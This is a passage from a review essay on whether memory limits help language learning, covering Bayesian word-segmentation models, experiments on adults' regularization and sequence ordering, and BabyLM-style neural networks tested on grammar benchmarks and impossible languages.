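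If the ideal learner does worse because it falsely assumes that words are independent, it should do better than limited learners when that assumption is true. Goldwater and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the words in the collection, which made them independent. They compared their ideal learner with two earlier programs, by Brent and Venkataraman, which also assume independent words but go through the speech only once. On the original speech, the ideal learner scored 53.8 and the other two about 68 and 69. On the shuffled speech, the ideal learner scored 95.6 and the other two about 81. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because only the order of the words had changed.

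The comparison also weakened the evidence from the earlier programs, whose scores had suggested that a learner could do fairly well by assuming that words are independent. Goldwater and colleagues calculated probabilities under Brent's model and found that the division full of joined phrases was more probable than both the division Brent's program had found and the correct one. The program had done well because its search missed this more probable division.

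### Syllables in place of single sounds

Infants start to find words at about seven months, when they may perceive speech as syllables and not yet as individual consonants and vowels. Phillips and Pearl (2012), in *"Less is More" in Bayesian word segmentation*, therefore ran the same learners on syllables, using the larger collection. Syllables leave fewer places for a boundary, but English has about 4,000 of them and only about 40 distinct sounds, so the learner has less evidence about each unit. These are the word scores:

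| Learner | Independent | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 53.1 | 77.1 |
| Best-guess | 58.8 | 75.1 |
| Random-choice | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| Recent-memory | 55.1 | 86.3 |

The random-choice learner now did about as well as the ideal learner, though it had failed with predictive words when it worked with single sounds. A limit that prevents success with one representation of speech can therefore do little harm with another. The recent-memory learner beat the ideal learner by nine points, this time with a short memory. Phillips and Pearl fixed d at 1.5 without tuning it, and at that value about 84% of the learner's decisions concerned the latest utterance.

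Phillips and Pearl (2015), in *The Utility of Cognitive Plausibility in Language Acquisition Modeling*, propose that the less accurate a learner's assumptions are, the more it can gain from inaccurate inference. They ranked the learners by how probable their divisions were under the model. The ideal learner came first, followed by the recent-memory, best-guess and random-choice learners. When the model assumes that words are independent, ranking the learners by word score gives exactly the opposite order, as the proposal predicts.

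This doesn't hold when the model assumes that each word depends on the one before it. The recent-memory learner's division was the second most probable, and its score was by far the best. The assumption is still false, because speech depends on more than the previous word, and joined words still made up 74% of the ideal learner's errors, compared with 37% of the recent-memory learner's. But a false assumption alone does not explain why this limit helped so much when the other two made little difference. Phillips and Pearl (2012) point out that the recent-memory learner concentrated on common words, which describes its advantage more than it explains it. That learner found 85% of the words in the test speech, counting repeats, and 77% of the distinct words, while the ideal learner found 72% and 80%.

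Much simpler methods also did well on syllables. Treating every syllable as a word scored 72.4, better than any of the learners that assumed independent words. A program by Constantine Lignos, which uses words it has already found to separate the words next to them, scored 87.0 on syllables without any Bayesian calculation, but only 7.0 on single sounds.

These scores all compare a learner's words with an adult's, but young children also join words and treat phrases such as *what's that* as single units. Phillips and Pearl recalculated the scores in 2015, accepting some plausible errors as correct, such as *isthata*. The scores rose by about two to four points and the learners stayed in the same order. A learner that makes children's mistakes could still be a better model of children than one with a higher score. This argument does not support the ideal learner with independent words, though,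 because according to Goldwater and colleagues, that learner joined many more phrases than researchers have found children joining.

### Comparing the learners with adults

Frank, Goldwater and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling human performance in statistical word segmentation*, tested whether the same things make segmentation harder for such models and for people. They invented languages with words such as *badutu* and *kagi*, and a speech synthesizer ran the words together without pauses. Adults listened and then chose between words from the language and sequences such as *dutuka*, which combines the end of one word with the start of another.

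The study had three experiments, each with between 63 and 101 participants. People did worse when sentences were longer, when they had heard less of the language, and when it had more words. With nine words in the language, they did not do reliably better than chance.

The ideal learner with independent words solved all of these languages, so Frank and colleagues compared changes in its confidence with changes in people's accuracy. The two matched fairly well when sentence length or amount of listening varied. But when the languages had more words, the learner's confidence rose while people's accuracy fell. Two simpler programs with no memory limits also did better with more words. In a language of three words, any word is followed by one of only two others, so a false word such as *dutuka* turns up often. With nine words, there are eight possible followers, and false words are easier to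 reject. People, however, had three times as many words to remember, and they heard each one about 67 times instead of 200 because the total amount of speech was the same.

Frank and colleagues then added limits to the ideal learner. When it received only 4% of the speech, larger vocabularies became harder for it, as they were for people, but it learned too gradually as the amount of speech increased. In the versions with forgetting, the learner went through the speech one sentence at a time and deleted something from its vocabulary whenever the vocabulary grew too large. Deleting words at random, deleting improbable words more often, and deleting single occurrences of words each reproduced the human pattern in all three experiments.

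Frank and colleagues chose the memory size to fit results consisting of only about 20 averages, and they acknowledge that the data influenced some of their other choices, so the good fit is weak evidence for any particular kind of forgetting. The ideal learner's failure to match people is more informative, because more data and clearer statistics helped it in a case where people got worse.

Memory limits gave people no visible advantage here. Words in the invented languages followed one another almost at random, so the assumption that words are independent was nearly true and caused little error for a memory limit to offset. This agrees with the result for shuffled speech.

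### Extending the result beyond finding words

These simulations imposed particular limits on the learner, and nobody has measured which of them, if any, resemble an infant's. The transcriptions were also simpler than real speech, because they showed each word with the same pronunciation every time and left out stress, which infants can use to find words. All the transcriptions were of English, which has so many one-syllable words that guessing "every syllable is a word" works well. Phillips and Pearl recommend testing other languages. The invented languages in the adult experiments used every word equally often, and Kurumada and colleagues (2013) identify the distribution of word frequencies as a key difference between such experiments and natural language.

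Phillips and Pearl leave open whether limits help with other parts of language learning. Researchers have built ideal learners for several of these, including speech sounds, word meanings and grammatical categories, and each could be rerun with limits. Grammar is harder to test. Perfors and colleagues' ideal learner mainly compared grammars written by hand, so a limited version would first need its own way of finding grammars.

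## Experiments on people with limited memory

Memory limits improved some of the simulated learners that searched speech for words. Elissa Newport had proposed in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can hold less in mind, an idea known as the "less is more" hypothesis.

Newport's evidence came from deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language (ASL) at different ages. Poletiek, Conway and colleagues (2018) summarize the results in *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*. Native signers scored highest on tests of grammar, followed by people who had learned ASL early and then by those who had learned it late. The late learners had made quick progress at first but were worse at combining simple parts into complex signs. Newport suggested that they had tried to learn complex signs whole, while young children could take in only small pieces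 and so learned the pieces first.

A rough count shows why retaining small pieces might help. Suppose a sign has three meaningful parts, such as a hand shape and a movement, and the event it describes has three matching features. A learner who takes in everything could link any of the seven combinations of parts to any of the seven combinations of features, which gives 49 possible links. A learner who retains one part and one feature at a time has only nine links to consider, including the three correct ones. An ideal learner could compare all 49 links, so retaining less would help only learners who can't.

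### Breaking words into parts

In 1999 Cochran, McDonald and Parault taught adults a modified version of ASL and gave some of them a second task to do at the same time. Perfors (2012), in *When do memory limitations lead to regularization?*, reports that the adults without the second task learned faster but made more errors from producing signs as unanalyzed wholes. Rohde and Plaut later disputed that this result supports Newport. Kempe and Brooks (2018), in *Linking Adult Second Language Learning and Diachronic Change*, reviewed this and other work and found no convincing evidence that limits help learners break words into parts. They also cite evidence that children often store whole phrases.

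Children may use smaller chunks than adults in some tasks, but that isn't always an advantage. In *Can Chunk Size Differences Explain Developmental Changes in Lexical Learning?*, Smalle, Bogaerts and colleagues (2016) asked children and adults to repeat lists of syllables, one of which recurred. When the other lists were rearrangements of the same syllables, children learned the recurring list less well, but adults did not. The researchers proposed that children had stored the list in short chunks, which are easier to confuse with parts of the other lists. When added pauses pushed adults into using short chunks, the shared syllables impaired their learning too.

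A more recent experiment temporarily reduced adults' capacity. In *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* (Smalle, Karantinou and Möttönen, 2026), 49 students listened to invented three-syllable words run together without pauses, for about three minutes per language. Before one session, they spent 16 minutes on a tiring memory task set to the fastest speed each could manage. Before the other, they solved anagrams. In each session they listened quietly to one language and repeatedly whispered "tah" while listening to another. Afterwards they chose between words from the language and sequences that straddled two words, so guessing would score 50%.

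The researchers used tests of memory span and attention to pick out 19 students with low cognitive resources and 24 with high ones. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Condition | Low resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, listening | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| Tired, listening | 71.9 | 75.2 |
| Rested, whispering | 62.3 | 64.8 |
| Tired, whispering | 63.5 | 66.9 |

When rested and listening quietly, the low-resource group did better than the high-resource group, which is consistent with Newport's hypothesis. Fatigue raised the high-resource group's scores by a statistically significant but small amount, less than one extra correct answer out of 18. The low-resource group's scores fell, though not reliably, so across all 43 students fatigue changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Smalle and colleagues had expected fatigue to help both groups. They suggest that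 learners need a minimum level of attention and that fatigue pushed the low-resource group below it.

Whispering interferes with the speech-motor system, which seems to help people pick words out of speech. Whispering lowered the low-resource group's scores by 14 points when they were rested. Whether a limit helps therefore depends on which ability it restricts and how much of that ability the person has to spare. The researchers say their results do not show that children learn language better because they have fewer cognitive resources.

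### Acquiring a rule that is not in the data

A second version of "less is more" concerns inconsistent input. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes a deaf child whose parents had learned ASL late and used several of its grammatical features inconsistently. The child's own signing was much more regular than theirs, although it differed from standard ASL in some ways.

When a child turns inconsistent usage into a consistent rule, which linguists call regularizing, an ideal learner's result does not predict what the child acquires. Suppose speakers add *ka* after a noun 60% of the time, with no pattern to when they add it. With enough examples, an ideal learner that allows for random variation will put the probability of *ka* at about 60%. If it speaks according to that probability, it will say *ka* about 60% of the time. A child who always says *ka* has acquired a rule that the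 speakers do not follow.

However, what learners say can differ from what they have learned. If a light flashes on 70% of trials and a person has to predict each one, always predicting a flash is right 70% of the time. Predicting a flash on a random 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Perfors notes that adults usually match the frequency in such tasks, while children are more likely to predict the common outcome nearly every time. An ideal learner would do the same if its goal was to guess correctly. So a child who regularizes may know the frequencies and still choose the most common form.

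The same ambiguity affects a 1997 finding that people with short memory spans were better at detecting correlations. Kareev, Lieberman and Lev thought these people relied on small samples, which tend to exaggerate correlations. In *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006) proposed instead that these people perceive correlations the same way others do but make simpler predictions.

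*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes laboratory experiments in which Carla Hudson Kam and Newport spent several days teaching 6-year-olds and adults artificial languages with unpredictable variation, then asked them to describe things in the language. The children tended to regularize, dropping all but one of the competing forms, while the adults were more likely to reproduce the variation.

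In a 2009 study, Hudson Kam and Newport taught a 51-word language in eight sessions over 9 to 12 days. Nouns came with a main determiner, a word like *the*, 60% of the time. In one version, nouns had no determiner the other 40% of the time. In others, between two and 16 rarer determiners shared that 40%. Kempe and Brooks report that adults regularized, or used one form more consistently than they had heard it, only when the variation was much more complex than it had to be for children. This would make sense if memory overload causes regularizing and children's memories overload sooner.

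### Loading adults' memory

Perfors tested this idea on 175 adults in seven groups of 25. They learned names for ten pictured objects. Each name consisted of a noun and a determiner, such as *churbit mog*. Every noun came with the main determiner 60% of the time and with each of four others 10% of the time. One group only learned the names, while the other six also had a second task, such as checking equations between pictures or holding six letters in mind while a name played.

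All six of these groups learned fewer nouns than the first group, so the tasks did use up capacity the learners needed. None of the six regularized more than the first group, and the only reliable difference was that one group, which had to memorize nonsense syllables, regularized less. People who scored lower on a separate test of working memory were also no more likely to regularize (the correlation was 0.02).

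Perfors then used a Bayesian model to work out when forgetting should lead to regularizing. In this type of model, the learner's probability that a noun will come with form i is

P(form i) = (n(i) + α) / (N + 6α)

Here N is the number of uses of the noun that the learner remembers, and n(i) is how many of them had form i. There are six forms because the learner also allows for a noun with no determiner. The number α sets the prior. When α is 1, the learner has no bias toward regularity. When α is 0.001, it strongly expects each noun to keep to a single form, but has no opinion about which. The formula gives these probabilities for the main determiner:

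| What the learner remembers | α = 1 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 uses, 12 with the main determiner | 50% | 60% |
| Two uses, both with the main determiner | 38% | 99.8% |

In Perfors's simulations, the learner regularized only when it had both a poor memory and a bias toward regularity. With a good memory, the evidence outweighed the bias. A learner with a poor memory but no bias had too little evidence to favor any form strongly. This pattern held for several kinds of forgetting, and it remained when the learner received 100 times as much data. Random forgetting does not make the remembered data more regular, because it removes common and rare forms in proportion to their frequency.

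A learner whose memory lost only the rare forms would regularize without any bias. Perfors thinks this unlikely. Such a learner would stop regularizing once it had encountered the rare forms often enough, but the deaf child did not become less consistent as he grew older.

If children have a stronger bias toward regularity than adults, they should sometimes change input that is already consistent, and they do. *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* reports an experiment in which people learned a language that always put adjectives on one side of the noun and numerals on the other. Adults reproduced this pattern perfectly. Children typically moved both to the same side, and they were as likely to choose the non-English order as the English one. Forgetting rare forms cannot explain this change, because the language had none.

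Memory may still matter when people speak. Perfors loaded memory only during learning. Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) loaded it during either learning or production, and found that a load during production reduced every kind of variation. They suggest that speakers prime themselves, so that using a form once makes them more likely to use it again. *Regularization behavior in a non-linguistic domain* reports that adults regularized when they had to track several frequencies at once, but reproduced the variation when they had only one to track. People in these experiments may have learned the frequencies correctly and still produced something more regular.

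### Simple sentences first

A learner can also start small because other people simplify what it hears. Adults tend to speak to young children in shorter, simpler sentences. Jeffrey Elman tested both limited memory and simplified input on neural networks in 1993, but Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce his results. In experiments on people, the two are often hard to separate. Kersten and Earles taught adults an artificial language by starting with single words and working up to three-word sentences. These adults did better than others who heard the material in random order. Kersten and Earles saw this as support for the idea that limits inside the learner help, but Rohde and Plaut pointed out that only the input had changed.

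Poletiek and colleagues studied the order of the input directly. Their participants saw strings of letters in which certain letters went together, much as a singular noun needs a singular verb. C could go with W, P with T, and Q with Z. The simplest strings were single pairs, such as *CW*. Longer strings had one pair nested inside another, as in *CPTW*, or three nested pairs, as in *CPQZTW*. After training, participants judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did.

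Within each experiment, everyone saw the same strings three times each. One group saw single pairs first, then strings with one embedded pair, then strings with two. Another group saw them in random order. An ideal Bayesian learner that treats the strings as independent examples would reach the same posterior either way, but the order affected how well people learned. In the first experiment, with 16 students, those who started with simple strings judged 63% of strings correctly, compared with 52% for the others. With 100 people recruited online, the scores were 56% and 51%.

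The larger experiment gives little support for the idea that starting small teaches people to handle embedding. People who started small scored 65% on single pairs, but only 53% on strings with one embedded pair and 50% on strings with two. They had learned something about which letters go together but little about how to find the pairs when other letters come between them.

Later experiments gave stronger results. Simple strings are also shorter, so Poletiek and colleagues designed a language in which some parts had more letters than others. This let them compare ordering strings by the number of embedded pairs with ordering them by length. Among 54 students, those given the first order scored 63%, those given the second scored 52%, and those given a random order scored 45%. On strings with two embedded pairs, the first group scored 58%.

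In a final experiment, 43 students saw syllables one at a time, as in speech. The scores were in the same order (65%, 61% and 54%), but the overall difference was not statistically reliable. When the researchers combined the last two experiments, ordering by structure was reliably better than ordering by length. Six of the 33 people trained with the ordering by structure scored above 80%, so a minority seem to have learned the whole system.

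These experiments are good evidence that the order of examples affects what people acquire, but none of them reduced anyone's memory, so they provide no evidence that a smaller memory helps. Order may matter because people's capacity is limited, but people with more capacity might have benefited just as much from the simple strings, or not have needed them.

### Melodies and the cost of searching

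Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, built a model in which order matters because the learner has limited memory and limited time to search. The model hears a melody note by note and tries to describe it with a short program. "Start at D and go up three steps", for example, produces D, E, F, G. It looks for a program that keeps this sum low:

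wrong notes + β × length of the program

β sets how heavily the model penalizes storing a long program. Given the notes D, E, F, B, the model may use the program above and wrongly recall the last note as G, because a correct description would take more memory.

The model can also search only a limited number of candidate programs and revise only some of its earlier decisions. If the melody continues B, B, B, the model may correct its mistake and treat the first B as the start of a run of repeated notes, but only if it can still revise that decision.

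The model also saves useful pieces of program in two libraries, one for the current melody and one that carries over to later melodies. A saved piece takes less memory to reuse, and the model is more likely to generate it. Two learners who hear the same melodies in a different order may therefore build different libraries and later find different things easy to learn. In simulations, the model described melodies more efficiently than four other models, including one that only stored repeated strings of notes and one that had a single library. When memory use was penalized extremely heavily, the second library no longer gave the model an advantage.

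Zhou and colleagues compared the models with people who learned real melodies online. When people misremembered a melody, they tended to simplify it, and they responded more slowly at the points where the model began a new piece of program. The model with two libraries also best predicted what individuals recalled and how they thought new melodies would continue.

The better fit is mainly evidence that people store and reuse structure in this way. The rival models differ chiefly in what they can store, so outperforming them is weaker evidence about whether human memory and search have these particular limits. The simplified recall is more direct evidence of a memory limit. It also fits Perfors's analysis, because the model is biased toward short programs, and its memory penalty makes that bias strong enough to override some of the notes it was given.

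### Other explanations of children's advantage

Smalle and colleagues list other reasons children may end up better at a language than people who start as adults. Children's brains may be more adaptable, they usually have more years of exposure, and they may care more about sounding like their peers. Adults' well-learned first language can also interfere with learning a new one. For example, they may listen for the cues that mark words in their first language and miss the patterns in the new one.

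Some of these explanations do not fit Newport's signers well. Mayberry (1993) describes them as highly practiced, so a simple lack of exposure is unlikely to explain their difficulties. A first language also can't interfere if the learner doesn't have one, and many deaf children have little access to any language before they meet a signed one. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, stresses that learning a language as an adult is different from learning a second language, though the two often go together.

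Mayberry's own findings also create a problem for the memory explanation. She compared people who had started learning ASL at the same late age, and so presumably with similar memory capacity. Those who already had a first language did better than those for whom ASL was the first. Going without a language in early childhood therefore seems to do harm of its own, which could explain part of the pattern Newport attributed to memory.

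If limited memory were generally an advantage, younger children should also learn patterns better than older ones. Poletiek and colleagues report that the few studies of how people pick up patterns without instruction have found either no difference or improvement with age. Kempe and Brooks add that adults often do better than children in controlled experiments on language learning. Newport's hypothesis could still hold for particular parts of grammar learned over many years, which short experiments cannot test. But the claim that children learn languages well because they remember less has little direct support, and the best evidence on regularizing suggests a difference in bias.

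## Neural networks trained on a child's amount of text

Researchers can choose every word a neural network reads, which they cannot do with a child, and they can start the network without any grammar. If it then learns a rule of English from 10 or 100 million words, those words contain enough information to learn the rule, and a learner with limited memory and computation can do it. If the network fails, a better learner might still learn the rule from the same words.

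Such a success would show more than the calculations about ideal learners do, because Hsu and Chater supplied the correct grammar themselves, whereas a network has to learn how to predict sentences. But networks also have inductive biases, so a success would show only that a learner needs no bias specific to language. Even that conclusion follows only if the network's text is no more informative than what a child hears.

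### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train language models on limited text. Its Strict-Small track allows 10 million words and its Strict track 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by age five. The 2026 round of BabyLM added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

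The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as *The dogs near the gate bark* and *The dogs near the gate barks*. A network is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgments score 96%.

Since 2025, the organizers have let a network read at most ten times the track's word limit, counting repeats, which allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be implausible for a child and would favor teams with more computing power.

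This change makes scores from different years hard to compare. The best BLiMP scores come from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, note that the original GPT-BERT models exceeded ten passes. They compare their own networks, called RecursiveGPT, with versions of GPT-BERT that kept to the limit. For the 2026 leaderboard, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give scores for ten leading Strict-Small models on September 8. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, give the highest Strict score as of May 6. These are the BLiMP scores, in percent:

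| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024, more than ten passes | 81 | 86 |
| GPT-BERT, 2025, ten passes | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Best RecursiveGPT, 2026, ten passes | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Best of the 2026 leaderboard scores | 73.1 | 80.8 |

A learner who knew the answer to 60% of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 80%, because guessing is right half the time. By the same calculation, a person who scores 90% knows the answer to 80% of the pairs, and the equivalent figure for the best Strict-Small model in the table under the current rules is about 46%.

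The drop of nine points between the two 10-million-word versions of GPT-BERT suggests that repetition matters a great deal, but the training text changed too. Two thirds of the 2024 version's training text came from outside the BabyLM collection, half of it from Cosmopedia, a set of texts that a much larger language model generated. This weakens any conclusion about children, since some of the examples came from a model trained on far more text than a child encounters.

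Even in the organizers' own collection, only some of the text resembles what a child hears. According to Charpentier and colleagues, 29% of it is conversation with children, 26% children's stories, 20% film subtitles and 15% simplified encyclopedia articles, with other dialogue making up the rest. A network also receives the words in writing, so it doesn't have to find them in a stream of sound as an infant does, but it can't see what anybody is talking about.

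A low score is weak evidence that a text can teach little, because a different network may learn more from the same text. Two of the official models for 2026 were trained on the same 10 million words, but *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 65.2% for the one based on GPT-2, a standard transformer design from 2019, and 71.7% for GPT-BERT. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) raised GPT-2's score on the 100-million-word track from 74.7% to 78.2% by letting the network learn how to divide words into pieces.

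Gülbahar and colleagues tested whether more computation helps when the amount of text is fixed. Making an ordinary transformer larger kept reducing its loss on the training text, but its scores on new tests eventually stopped improving or got worse. RecursiveGPT instead runs the same block of calculations up to 24 times, which adds computation without adding many parameters. Trained on the same 100 million words, a version with 124 million parameters scored 80.1% on BLiMP, slightly above the 79.7% of an ordinary transformer with 1.22 billion.

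Grammar scores also depend on the language and the test. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a GPT-2 model on 92 million words of French, about 66 million of them from Wikipedia and only about 2 million from a collection of conversations with children. The model scored 86.0% on pairs of sentences in Quebec French, higher than the best 2026 leaderboard scores they found for English, Dutch or Chinese. Those tests use different sentence pairs, so the result doesn't show that French is easier to learn.

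Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM models do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which was trained on vastly more text. So a shortage of text can't be the only reason models score below people. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. People judge whether a sentence sounds right, while a network's score depends on probabilities, which also reflect how common the words are and how likely the meaning is.

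### Rules that the networks miss

An average over 67,000 pairs can hide how models do on the rules that linguists argue about most. BLiMP mainly covers grammar that comes up often in any large collection of text, not the rarer rules in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In 2026 Xiulin Yang and colleagues published PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 pairs that test such rules. It includes the *wanna* rule, which Hsu and Chater estimate would take an ideal learner thousands of years to learn.

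Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on mostly spoken language scored 65% on PoSH-Bench after 10 million words and 69% after 50 million. Models trained on the same amounts of Wikipedia text scored 49% and 57%. Both sets of models did little better than chance on the test items about forming questions.

In an earlier experiment, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) tested the question rule more directly. They trained two networks, a transformer and an LSTM, on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, about a year and a half of speech at Hsu and Chater's rate. An LSTM is an older design that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. The researchers then gave the networks examples of statements turned into questions, using only cases where moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary give the same result. In new cases where the two rules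 differ, both networks followed the wrong rule clearly more often than the correct one. The transformer followed the correct rule 26% of the time and the LSTM 15%.

Perfors and colleagues' ideal learner inferred from about nine days of speech that English has phrases inside phrases. The networks were trained on far more and still didn't use that structure to form questions. This shows that the information Perfors and colleagues found in the speech is not enough to make an ordinary network generalize as children do. It isn't quite a case of an ideal learner succeeding where a limited one fails, because, as Berwick et al. object, a hierarchical grammar doesn't guarantee the right rule for questions.

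The same two networks did poorly on other unusual questions. English allows *Which article did you file without reading?*, where *article* is the object of both verbs, but the question becomes ungrammatical if *file* has its own object. The transformer preferred the correct sentence in 31% of such pairs and the LSTM in 49%. On a related rule about verbs joined by *and*, the transformer scored 69% and the LSTM 21%. These uneven results suggest that the networks were relying on superficial patterns that happened to help with one rule and hurt with another.

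Researchers disagree about what these results show. Wilcox (2025) and the other organizers of the first challenge say it demonstrated that a model can learn robust generalizations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a way that is plausible for a person. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models refute neither the need for inborn grammar nor the case against it, because they perform worse than people overall and fail on the most disputed rules. The two positions are easier to reconcile rule by rule. Networks have shown that ordinary agreement, for example, needs no inborn grammar. Nobody has shown this for the rule about questions, but the failures so far don't show that this rule requires inborn grammar either.

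Bazin and colleagues also found that the type of text made little consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, although models trained on spoken language did better on PoSH-Bench. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently. Conversation might help a child mainly because it refers to things the child can see, and a network trained only on transcripts lacks that help.

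### Removing the direct examples

A network that gets a rare construction right may have seen it in its training text. To rule this out, researchers delete every example they can find and train a new network on what remains. If the new network still learns the construction, it must have relied on indirect evidence or on its own bias.

In 2024, Misra and Mahowald studied how neural networks learn phrases such as *a beautiful five days*, which are odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. They trained transformers on about 100 million words of BabyLM text, with and without the construction, and tested whether the networks preferred it to altered versions such as *a five beautiful days*. The networks that had never seen the construction did worse than those that had, but still much better than chance.

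When Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases such as *a few days*, the networks did worse again. These phrases are indirect evidence for the rarer construction because they show that *a* can come before a plural noun when a word for a quantity stands between them. The design and training of the networks stayed the same, so the missing data must have caused the decline. Any remaining ability could reflect other indirect evidence or the networks' bias, and the experiment can't separate the two.

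Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to many constructions, using both transformers and LSTMs. For instance, they removed sentences in which a phrase comes between the subject and its verb, as in *the keys to the cabinet are*, and tested whether the networks could still make the verb agree with *keys*. Both kinds of network did surprisingly well across constructions. The transformers were better at predicting text in general, but no better at learning from indirect evidence.

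These results weaken one step in the argument for inborn grammar, the inference that children who hear no examples of a construction have no evidence about it. They are consistent with Perfors and colleagues' view that evidence for one rule can support another. But they cover only the constructions researchers have tested, and success with *a beautiful five days* doesn't make up for failure with questions.

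### Languages that no people speak

Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in 2023 that language models reveal nothing about human language because they learn possible and impossible languages equally well. An impossible language has rules that no human language uses, such as one that determines a word's position by counting. If people can't learn such languages and a network can, the network lacks a bias that people have.

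In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim by training a small GPT-2 model on each of several altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions put the words of each sentence in a random order, some shuffled them by a fixed scheme, and some reversed part or all of the sentence. In others, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English most efficiently. Some reversed versions were only slightly harder to learn than ordinary English, but scrambled text was much harder.

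Whether a result like this shows a bias depends on how the text was altered. A random order destroys information, so even an ideal learner would predict the text less well. If every sentence is reversed instead, no information is lost, and an ideal learner could predict whole sentences as well as before, after the few extra bits needed to state "reverse each sentence". If a network does worse on reversed text, the difference must come from the network.

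*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 model reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.81 on a reversed version, and 1.63 on a version where negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. But the paper reports only one training run for each version, and the gap for the odd-or-even rule is suspiciously large. A model that learned everything except that rule should have a loss only about one bit per sentence higher, because it wouldn't know whether to expect a negation. If the losses are in nats, the usual unit, the measured gap is more than one bit per token, so something besides the rule probably accounts for most of it.

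In 2025, Tim Hunter replied that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. Linguists claim that the rules of human grammar refer to phrases instead of counting words. In the closest comparison, the marker came either directly after the verb or four words later. Neither position requires the network to recognize a phrase, so the result may show only that networks learn short-distance rules more easily.

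Other replies give reasons to doubt that the pattern holds more widely. *Anything Goes?* (2025) repeated the tests in several language families. Networks mostly learned a language better than its own impossible variants, but some impossible variants of one language were easier to learn than other real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) used more languages and more alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions of a language about equally easily.

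Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that networks are wrong as models of human learning if they learn even some languages that people can't, even if they have trouble learning others. This is a fair test only if people can't learn those languages, and there is little direct evidence of that. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) accepts an earlier complaint that no one has justified this assumption empirically. It also says that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary.

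Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that transformers have some bias toward ordinary word order, and weak evidence that this bias resembles the human one. They have little bearing on whether English speech contains enough information to learn English, because that doesn't depend on how a network would handle a language that nobody speaks.

### Elman's small networks

The experiments described so far varied the data or compared different networks. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman varied the memory of one type of network, and his results became the best-known evidence from a computer model for Newport's "less is more" hypothesis. His network read sentences in a small artificial language one word at a time and predicted the next word. The sentences could contain clauses inside other clauses, and verbs had to agree with subjects that could be several words earlier.

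The network failed when it was trained on the whole language from the start with its full memory. It succeeded when it was trained on simple sentences first and complex ones later. It also succeeded on the full mixture of sentences when Elman cleared its memory after every three or four words at first and then gradually lengthened the interval. He concluded that the network had to start small. A short memory limited it to local patterns, which gave it a basis for learning longer ones.

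Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this result in 1999. Their networks, of the same general type, learned such languages from full sentences with full memory. They then made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. Starting with simple sentences or a short memory now made learning worse. Such restrictions give a learner clues about which words belong together even when they are far apart, and a network that starts this way can't use those clues at first.

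The BabyLM challenge has since produced many tests of the other half of Elman's idea, putting simple material first. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues report that improving the training objective and network design worked better. Hand-designed orderings did less well than methods that chose examples by their effect on the network or by the uncertainty of its predictions. Some smaller networks did benefit when the text progressed from simple to complex.

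### Transformers with fading memory

A transformer has a perfect record of every token in its context window, the stretch of text that it can read at once. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, made this record fade. They multiplied the weight that attention gives to each earlier token by a retention value between 0 and 1. For a token d places back, in a window of n tokens, the value is

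B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα))

α controls how steeply memory fades, and e is the constant 2.718. E is the size of a buffer in which memory stays perfect, so B(d) is 1 whenever d is less than E. With α = 2, a buffer of 10 tokens and a window of 266, the first token beyond the buffer keeps 64% of its weight, a token 25 places back keeps 40%, and one 73 places back keeps 22%.

The experiments used transformers with 13.7 million parameters, trained in matched pairs. Both models in a pair started with the same random parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only the memory differed. The main comparisons used ten pairs.

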